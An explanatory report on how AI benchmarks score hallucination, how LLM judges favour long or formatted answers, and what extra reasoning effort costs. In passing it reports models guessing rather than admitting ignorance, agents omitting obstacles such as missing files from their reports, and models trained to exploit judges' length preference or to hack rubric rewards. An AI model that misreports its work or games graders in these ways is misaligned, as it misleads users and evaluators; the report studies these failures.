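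Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used an LLM judge that could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood. The researchers doubt that more hallucination tests will help much while these benchmarks dominate the rankings. They also point out that giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing useful.

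According to Kalai and colleagues, falsehoods originate in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and they occur even if everything in the text is true. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. Developers could later train the model to abstain on those birthdays, but right-or-wrong grading gives them little reason to.

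This argument shows what a score-maximising model would do, but not how hard companies push for such scores. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence. It reports that training a model with rewards for right answers alone often worsens its calibration and increases its wrong answers in other subjects. When models instead had to state a confidence level with each answer, and the reward included a Brier score that penalised confident wrong answers more than hesitant ones, both accuracy and calibration improved. A developer therefore doesn't necessarily have to give up one to get the other.

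### Setting a price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and telling the model about it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

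| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |

The paper mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. At a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1, and at 0.9 it is 9.

Some school and university entrance exams have used penalties of this kind, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the confidence threshold in the instructions because the right amount of caution depends on the use. If it is left out, cautious and bold models are answering under different assumptions, and the choice of penalty decides which scores higher. Stating it also lets evaluators ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether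 the model abstains on the appropriate questions each time.

The researchers concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is still crude. A slightly wrong date and a dangerous drug dose count equally as wrong, and the categories leave out the many ways a careful person can hedge.

### Questions and grading in AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and engineering. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only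 an expert would know the answers.

Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones.

The model has no search engine or other tools. Its instructions ask for just the answer and add that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong, but they don't state a threshold. A second model then puts each answer into one of four categories. The examples in this table are answers to a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, where the correct answer is 24.8:

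| Grade | Example | Effect on net score | Place in the hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "24.8" | +1 | Left out |
| Partially correct | "25" | 0 | Bottom of the fraction only |
| Incorrect | "28.0" | −1 | Top and bottom |
| Not attempted | "I'm not certain" | 0 | Bottom only |

A hedged answer counts as not attempted, even if it includes the right one. For example, suppose a model is asked who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, and it says it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the model neither gains nor loses a point.

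If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two measures are:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses one point, which is the penalty for a threshold of 0.5, so a guess raises the expected score if it is more likely right than wrong. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original study, where only three scored above zero. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty.

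Each model takes the test once. Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times and found that the net score barely changed. One run is therefore enough to rank models, but it doesn't show whether a model answers the same questions correctly each time.

### A lower error count and a higher hallucination rate

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get fully right, not among all the answers it gave. It therefore doesn't measure how many such questions there were.

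Descriptions of the hallucination rate are sometimes imprecise. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced its results for Claude Fable 5.1, it described the model's rate of 72.6% as how often the model attempted the questions it didn't get right. But the model attempted 93.4% of all questions and got 67.2% right, so it attempted about 80% of those it didn't get right. The published figure is lower because, consistent with the paper's formula, it doesn't count partially correct answers, about 2% of the total, as hallucinations.

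Take two invented models that each answer 100 questions, with no partially correct answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong | 20 | 18 |
| Abstained | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 29% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate | 20/50 = 40% | 18/30 = 60% |
| Net score | 30 | 52 |
| AA Index points for accuracy | 5 | 7 |
| AA Index points for not hallucinating | 3 | 2 |
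| Total AA Index points | 8 | 9 |

Model B knows more than Model A, makes fewer errors and is right more often when it answers. But its hallucination rate is 50% higher, because the rate is a share of the questions a model doesn't know, and B has fewer of those. B scores only one point higher on the AA Index because 10% of the index's weight is on accuracy and 5% is on the hallucination rate.

### What the AA Index rewards at the margin

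The last row of the table uses the formula 10c + 5 × (1 − i/(1 − c)), where c and i are now the shares of all questions that a model gets right and wrong. It shows whether a model would gain by answering questions it currently abstains from.

Suppose Model A answers a few more questions on a long test. For each additional 1% of the test it gets right, it gains 0.10 points for accuracy but loses 0.04 because its existing errors become a larger share of the questions it didn't get right, so the net gain is 0.06. For each additional 1% it gets wrong, it loses 0.10. A guess therefore raises its expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.10/(0.10 + 0.06), or 62.5%.

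Model B's score doesn't rise when it answers correctly instead of abstaining, because the higher hallucination rate exactly offsets the gain in accuracy. Each 1% of the test that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining lowers its score by about 0.17 points. Guessing therefore cannot raise its score, even when the model is almost certain of the answer.

More generally, the break-even chance is 1/(1 + 2u − h), where u is the share of questions the model doesn't get right and h is its hallucination rate. For a model that declines every question, it is one in three. It tends to rise as a model learns more and can pass 100%, at which point even replacing an abstention with a right answer lowers the score.

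Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of answers right and a net score (right minus wrong) of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, is therefore about 57% (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding). If it correctly answered 30 questions that it now declines, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise to 60% and its AA Index score would fall by about 0.04 points. If it declined 30 questions that it now gets wrong, its index score would rise by 0.24 points, slightly more than the 0.21 it would gain by answering them correctly.

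These amounts are too small to influence how a company trains a model. But the quirk shows that the index sets no fixed standard for how cautious a model should be, and Kalai and colleagues wanted evaluators to state one. The net score is easier to interpret because its threshold is always 50%.

### How the scores have moved

The table follows each company's models from late 2025 or early 2026. The share of wrong answers is calculated from published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate, so the figures are approximate.

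| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | – | – | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 66% or less | 4% or less | 4% |

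Artificial Analysis warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions of the test. But most models scored lower on version 1.1 because it left out easy questions, so Claude Fable 5.2's lead over its predecessor is probably larger than it looks.

Wrong answers have become much rarer in all three model families with figures from several points in time, though for different reasons. Claude models improved by knowing more. Their hallucination rate is no lower than it was in 2025, but there are far fewer questions they can't answer. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the share of wrong answers rose by the same amount, so the net score stayed level.

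Gemini models improved mainly by declining more questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate as 88%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 38 points lower. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy fell by about one point. If nothing else changed between the two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined about 19 questions per 100 that Gemini 3 Pro would have answered, and about 18 of those answers would have been wrong. Declining the same number at random would have removed about 11 right answers and eight wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore declined mostly where it would have been wrong, which is better evidence that it can recognise the limits of its knowledge than a low hallucination rate alone. In the Princeton study, by contrast, agents made little progress at spotting their own failures, although recalling a fact is much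 simpler than a long web search.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon now have the lowest rates on the results page, at 4% each. Neither can have got more than about 66% of the questions right, because its net score would then have been above the third-place model's 64. They therefore can answer fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.2, or decline some they could have got right, or both. A hospital might accept fewer right answers in exchange for the lower rate, while someone looking for leads to check might prefer the model that answers more.

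OpenAI's change came later. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never admitted ignorance, but GPT-6 Astra cut the rate from 92% to 51%. Artificial Analysis found that its accuracy also rose by four points, so this model too mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong.

The same model can have a very different hallucination rate on another test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first listed a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and, a few hours later, 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimate of the models' performance. Neither of Astra's figures necessarily conflicts with 51%. A model that got 96 questions right, got two wrong and declined two would be wrong on 2% of all questions but have a hallucination rate of 50% by Artificial Analysis's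 formula. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the publisher says what it is a share of.

### Whether hallucination rates follow the index

Composite benchmark scores don't show that models are becoming more reliable. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on the AA Index with 53 points each, but their hallucination rates were 51% and 73%. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but its hallucination rate is about 14 times Gemini 4 Carbon's. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that would be a poor choice for knowledge questions.

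A model can also top the index while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 ranked first on an earlier version of the index, with 61 points, although its hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

Jackson and colleagues found the same lack of connection in 2025. Several models with strong index scores, such as MiniMax M2, did badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did well. Among models whose size is public, larger ones answered more questions correctly but didn't consistently hallucinate less. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, got only 16% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model could be useful alongside a search engine, because it can detect when a search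 is needed.

The correlation between AA-Omniscience and other benchmarks in Zhu's leaderboard study may therefore come mostly from accuracy. The tendency to guess seems to depend more on how each company trains its models. Google and OpenAI both reduced guessing sharply from one release to the next, without waiting for a much more capable model.

The best choice of model can also depend on the subject, and a single hallucination rate for all subjects would not show this. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science.

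Comparing the models' rates is more informative than looking at any one figure. None of these rates is an estimate of how often a chatbot misleads its users, because the questions are deliberately more obscure than most people's and many products let the model search the web. The questions are all in English and draw heavily on British and American sources. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit OpenAI's models because GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original set.

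### Stated confidence and hidden errors

Models' confidence ratings on HLE-Diamond could provide a check that doesn't depend on abstention. But the scores Artificial Analysis reports for that test, overall and for its reasoning and knowledge halves, measure accuracy rather than calibration.

Some of the company's newer tests outside the AA Index give more weight to reliability. Its Decision Index, for models that choose between set options, includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. According to Artificial Analysis, it also tests whether a model makes the same decision when the options are reordered or reworded. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, compares each document a model writes with the source files. A document that meets every criterion in the rubric still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination.

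Even that test checks for false statements, and a report can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If a model can't open a spreadsheet and writes a sales summary without last month's figures, every number in the summary may be correct, but the reader will still draw the wrong conclusion unless the model mentions the gap.

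Failing to report what it couldn't do is an agent's equivalent of guessing when it should abstain. A grader that looks only at the finished work gives no credit for admitting that a file was missing, and may mark the work down if the admission makes it look incomplete. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam, so a model that gives the same right answer every time won't necessarily report what it couldn't do.

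OpenAI found that the models failed to report obstacles much less often when given extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent. People who use the models through other software may not get those instructions, and would then have to write their own.

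## Experiments on answer length and judges' preferences

The LLM judges of 2024 clearly favoured longer answers, and some current judges still do. Part of this preference is reasonable, because longer answers often contain more useful information. Tests that make up 35% of the AA Index's weight involve judgements that length could influence. A rough calculation suggests that wordier answers could raise a model's score by one or two points, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores but not to explain the index's overall rise.

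### Estimating preferences at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 everyday requests to a chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from a reference model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and a model's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that changing a model's instructions could easily shift that score. Asking the reference model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 22.9%, while asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

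To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

chance of winning = σ(model + length + instruction)

length = φ × tanh((L₁ − L₂) / s)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI formula. L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the model's answer and the reference answer, s is the typical spread of the differences between these lengths, and φ is how strongly length affects this model's chances. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph has less effect than the one before. The instruction term accounts for some requests being harder than others for the reference model.

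They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the judge would have preferred the model's answer if both answers had been equally long. For example, if the length term is 0.6 and the other two terms add up to zero, the model wins 65% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

| Model | Correction | Asked to be brief | Standard | Asked for detail |
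|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Equal length | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | None | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Equal length | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction removed most of the swing for GPT-4 Turbo but less for Claude 2.1. It also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although that improvement falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

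One older version of GPT-4, whose answers were short, gained 20 places. The models that lost the most were openly available ones that developers had trained on preference judgements. This fits the suspicion that such models had learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer answers.

Correcting for length can also create a new way to inflate scores. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the reference and about as long. Because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness, the corrected win rate rose to 25.9%, while the uncorrected rate was 3.7%. Restricting the size of the length term reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

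### When length carries information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges respond to what the extra words in a longer answer contain. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. They measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer's text is given the question.

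They then varied one part while holding the other roughly constant. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%, so the judge was not just favoring longer answers. Filling the answer with broad, unrelated details also lowered the win rate, while asking for thorough coverage raised it. A prompt that asked for a detailed, relevant and logical answer raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%.

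People reacted in much the same way. The table compares human votes on three sets of GPT-4 answers with the judge's verdicts before and after correcting for length.

| GPT-4's instructions | Human votes | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

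The length correction moved the score away from human votes in all three cases, even though it had improved agreement with Chatbot Arena. These results are compatible because the Chatbot Arena test ranks different models, while each of the three cases compares versions of the same model. The correction also estimates the preference between answers of equal length, so it shouldn't be expected to match votes on answers of different lengths.

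Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. In that comparison, the answers to their combined prompt won 58.9% of human votes and 57.8% of the judge's, so about eight of the judge's 20 extra percentage points remained. However, GPT-4 had to write new reference answers of the required lengths, and the quality of the reference answers may have changed too.

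They also used this method to estimate how much of an apparent improvement in models is due to length. Direct preference optimisation, a way of training a model to produce the kinds of answers people prefer, made the answers of three Tülu 2 models about 40% to 45% longer and raised the models' AlpacaEval win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Against references of similar length, the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points, or 68% to 84% of the original gains. Most of the improvement was therefore not due to length, at least for these three models.

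### Human voters' taste for length

Chatbot Arena's ratings depend on human taste, and in 2024 its developers tried to separate style from substance. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the regression that turns votes into ratings: answer length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. They divided each difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 2% between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 33% between answers of 20 and 40.

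With these features included, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length had a much larger effect than any formatting feature.

Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational, so it can't establish what caused the votes. A model that works through a problem step by step may write longer answers and also get more of them right. Controlling for length would then take away credit for better reasoning.

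A more direct test is to reverse which answer is longer. In the original data for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers generated versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the better ones and asked the same people to judge the pairs again. The better answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The two rates average 57%, so only about a third of the better answers' original lead remains when length is balanced between the two sides. The researchers caution that the rewritten answers may also have contained more useful analysis.

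These people's votes are an excellent measure of quality if the longer answers were more useful, but a poor one if people simply liked length, and the votes alone can't show which was the case. Tests in which researchers already know the better answer avoid this problem. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, studied 33 reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer and which developers use in training. From each answer's reward, they subtracted the average reward for answers of similar length. The reward models then picked the better of two answers more often, by 3.1 percentage points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 9.2. Length was therefore misleading most of these models, but for some it carried useful information.

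An LLM judge can also be less sensitive to length than people. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports this for a model that gave essays a single overall mark. This makes agreement with human markers a questionable goal, because a judge could increase it by copying their preference for long essays.

### Current judges

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether judges still favour length, partly because they test it differently. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles. Among pairs with a clear verdict, the longer summary won about 74% of the time, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. These summaries were not controlled for length, so the longer ones may have won because they covered more of the article.

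*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested judges' preference for length using 50 pairs of answers with the same content. In each pair, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge would have called a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A similar test compared answers that used headings, bold type and lists with answers in plain prose.

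| Judge | Bias towards longer answer | Bias towards formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five LLM judges favoured padded answers, one was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short version. All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one had lost part of its content, so even Claude Sonnet 4 did not penalise length itself. Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. But in Chatbot Arena, length affected human votes more than formatting did, so a correction that suits human voters may not suit an LLM judge.

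*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found that obvious filler lowered an answer's chances of being preferred, which matches Hu and colleagues' result for repeated text. Weaker judges rewarded answers that seemed to elaborate on the point, while Claude Opus 4.8 was close to neutral. A developer therefore couldn't raise a score much by making a model repeat itself, but might do so by training it to add plausible detail.

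*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports the most reassuring result, a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The study used only one set of judging instructions and one measure of length, and it warns against assuming that the bias has disappeared elsewhere. Its figures aren't directly comparable with Soumik's, but together the studies suggest that length bias depends on the judge and the task, so evaluators have to check for it on each benchmark.

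### Rubrics and the length of an answer

A rubric limits the judge's freedom, but a longer answer has more chances to meet the rubric's criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two models answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and then grade all the answers. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74.

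On average, though, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored almost the same, 87.5% and 86.8% of full marks, even though Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long (about 520 characters, against 230). Lin concludes that answers covering more of the criteria are both longer and better, but that a wordier style earns no extra marks.

That is probably right for exams like these, although a comparison of two models can't prove it. If Claude Sonnet 5's answers were slightly worse, a bonus for length could have hidden the difference. The exams also had official answers for most questions. When Lin removed the criteria but kept the official answers, the grading hardly changed. Removing the official answers as well raised scores by 7.4% of full marks and made the judges disagree more. Longer answers may therefore get a bonus on tasks without a reference answer, such as writing a business report.

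*PerceptionRubrics* (2026), which grades image descriptions against a rubric, also found little connection between length and score. The correlation was 0.17 for Kimi K2.6 and indistinguishable from zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Length seems to matter more when developers train a model to score well on a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replies grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer replies met more of the criteria that require something to be present, such as a mention of a side effect, but did no better on those that require something to be absent, such as a false claim. The study notes that every additional claim is another chance to be wrong, although it doesn't establish that the rubric caused the growth in length. A model could thus earn a higher rubric score while making more factual errors and so becoming less reliable.

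### How HealthBench adjusts for length

HealthBench, which grades replies to health questions against rubrics written by doctors, subtracts points for long replies. Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's formula for each reply:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

The length adjustment subtracts about six percentage points from a reply of 3,000 characters and adds six to one of 1,000 characters. On HealthBench Professional, a related set of 525 conversations with clinicians, the adjustment is 1.47 points per 500 characters. It is based on how scores changed when models wrote longer or shorter replies, according to *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026).

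In published results, the length adjustment raises some scores and lowers others. LLM Reference's *HealthBench*, a page on a benchmark-tracking website, lists a GPT-5.6 model with a raw score of 55.6 and an average reply of 1,764 characters. That average is 236 characters below the threshold, which adds 1.4 points and brings the score to 57.0. LLM Reference also lists GPT-5.6 Terra on HealthBench Professional, with a raw score of 62.4 and an average reply of 3,618 characters. The formula lowers that score to about 57.6.

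The fixed rate is simple but crude. A patient may need a long explanation of a complicated treatment, but the formula deducts points for useful sentences at the same rate as for padding. A 100-character reply that meets no criteria would gain about 11 points. Artificial Analysis also publishes the raw score and average length, so readers can see how much the adjustment changes the result.

The clinical reasoning benchmark partly addresses this problem by giving zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, however short it is. Its reference length is the median length of answers from the ten models tested, so "too long" means longer than those models usually write, which may differ from what a doctor would consider too long.

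### How far length could move an index

No published study appears to have measured how answer length affects scores on AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA or a whole composite index. GDPval-AA is another Artificial Analysis test of office work, and its score comes entirely from judges' choices between pairs of submissions. It was part of the AA Index until version 5, so scores on earlier versions also depended partly on judges' preferences.

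Judges' preferences about length affect the current index most directly through AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 15%. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash judge its head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies and a statistical model that allows for unreliable verdicts, but neither would remove a preference that all three judges share. The published method for AA-Briefcase doesn't include a correction for length. An older Claude Opus model showed almost no preference about length, but older Gemini models favoured longer answers.

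The experiments above give a rough idea of the possible effect. On the chess scale, a win rate of w corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w)) Elo points, and 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase correspond to 0.75 index points. The last column assumes that length affects the comparisons of analysis and presentation but not the rubric, and that analysis, presentation and the rubric count equally.

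| Result | Win rate | Elo lead | Index points, whole rating affected | Index points, two of three parts affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo asked for detail | 64% | 102 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Hu and colleagues: GPT-4 with the combined prompt | 70% | 149 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Soumik: padded answers, Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 72% | 164 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Longer of two summaries | 74% | 182 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

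The row for Soumik counts ties as half a win. In the more extreme case of a terse model against a very wordy one, the difference between GPT-4 Turbo's brief and detailed answers equals about 313 Elo points, or 2.3 index points if it affects the whole rating. These estimates are generous because they attribute every extra win to length, although some of the longer answers were better. They also come from short texts and mostly older judges, and nobody knows whether the same preferences apply to a folder of reports and spreadsheets.

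Longer answers could also raise index scores a little through the tests graded with rubrics. The GDP.pdf judge doesn't see the source document, so a false statement that no criterion covers doesn't lower the model's score. The rubric judges in AA-Briefcase don't see the source files either. If GDP.pdf scores rose with length as fast as HealthBench scores do, lengthening answers from 2,000 to 4,000 characters would add 12 percentage points to a model's GDP.pdf score and 0.6 points to its index score. FrontierCode also uses a rubric, but none of these experiments shows whether judges prefer longer code changes.

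The remaining 65% of the index comes from tests that check the result automatically or compare an answer with a reference. On these tests, a long explanation doesn't raise the score of a wrong answer. How much judges' preferences can affect the ECI depends on how many of its 41 benchmarks leave room for them. Tests such as GSM8K and ARC-AGI don't, because their questions have definite right answers.

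An advantage of one or two points could decide first place, which two models shared in September, but it is small compared with the seven-point rise in the leading score from 58 in October to 65 now. The advantage could still grow over time because Artificial Analysis fixes GPT-5.5's rating at 1000. If newer models all wrote longer reports than GPT-5.5 and the judges favored them for their length, every new model's score would rise.

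Artificial Analysis could measure the effect of length using the submissions and verdicts it already has, by adding length to its rating calculation as Chatbot Arena did. That would not show whether the longer reports were better. In a stronger test, an expert would shorten some submissions without removing any findings, and the same judges would compare them again.

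## Longer reasoning and higher scores

A judge's preference for long answers might change a model's AA Index score by a point or two, but the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers can change the score much more. GPT-6 Astra scores 14 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest. Some new models have scored higher than their predecessors partly by using more tokens, but others have gained just as much while using fewer.

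### How extra reasoning raises a score

A language model writes one token at a time and does a similar amount of calculation for each one. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation before it answers and build on the results it has already written.

*Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 comparison by Nous Research, includes a problem about six apple trees. The number of apples goes up in equal steps from tree to tree, the fullest tree has twice as many as the emptiest, and there are 990 apples in total. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked out that the emptiest tree must hold five steps' worth of apples and the fullest ten. The six trees therefore hold 45 steps' worth, each step is 22 apples, and the fullest tree has 220. The model then checked the total. A grader that only compares the final answer with 220 doesn't score this working, but the working still makes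 a correct answer more likely.

More tokens don't always mean better reasoning. On one problem, gpt-oss-120b used 268 reasoning tokens, while DeepSeek R1 used an average of 3,104 to reach the same answer. Nous Research also found that reasoning models spent hundreds of tokens on questions such as what the capital of Australia is.

Agents can also use extra tokens to check their work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks. On the three benchmarks where it examined checking, agents that checked their work, for example by writing tests or comparing search results, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation. Agents may be more likely to reach the checking stage when a task is already going well.

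### What each extra point costs

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's results at five effort settings on version 5.0.1 of the index. The token figures are totals for the whole index, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Effort | AA Index | Output tokens | Minutes per task | Extra tokens per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | – |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 0.9 million |
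| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 2.5 million |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | No visible gain |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 11 million |

OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for this model. At that price, raising the effort from low to medium for one run of the index adds about $44 in output tokens for each point gained, while raising it from extra high to max adds about $550 per point. The scores are rounded, so the second figure could be anywhere from about $370 to $1,100.

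According to Artificial Analysis, the cost per task, which also includes input tokens, rises from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at max. The extra 14 points therefore cost about 34 cents each per task, compared with about 3 cents each for the first 43. This is probably partly because the easier tasks need little reasoning, so the extra tokens go mostly to the harder ones.

Claude Fable 5.1 shows a similar pattern. When Anthropic released it in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored 58 at low effort and 66 at max effort on the version of the index then in use, and that it used 11 times as many tokens at max effort. The last one-point gain added $1.04 to the cost of each task.

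On version 5.0 of the index, raising effort from extra-high to max did not improve the score. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a score of 50 at extra-high effort and 49 at max, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra-high setting cost $10.85 per task, and the most expensive setting, presumably max, cost about $13. Customers who chose max would therefore pay about a fifth more for no measured benefit.

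These costs are comparable only within one version of the index. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra's cost at $3.26 per task at max effort, about half the later figure. The later figure is higher because the newer version of the index uses different tests that take more work, not because OpenAI raised its price per token.

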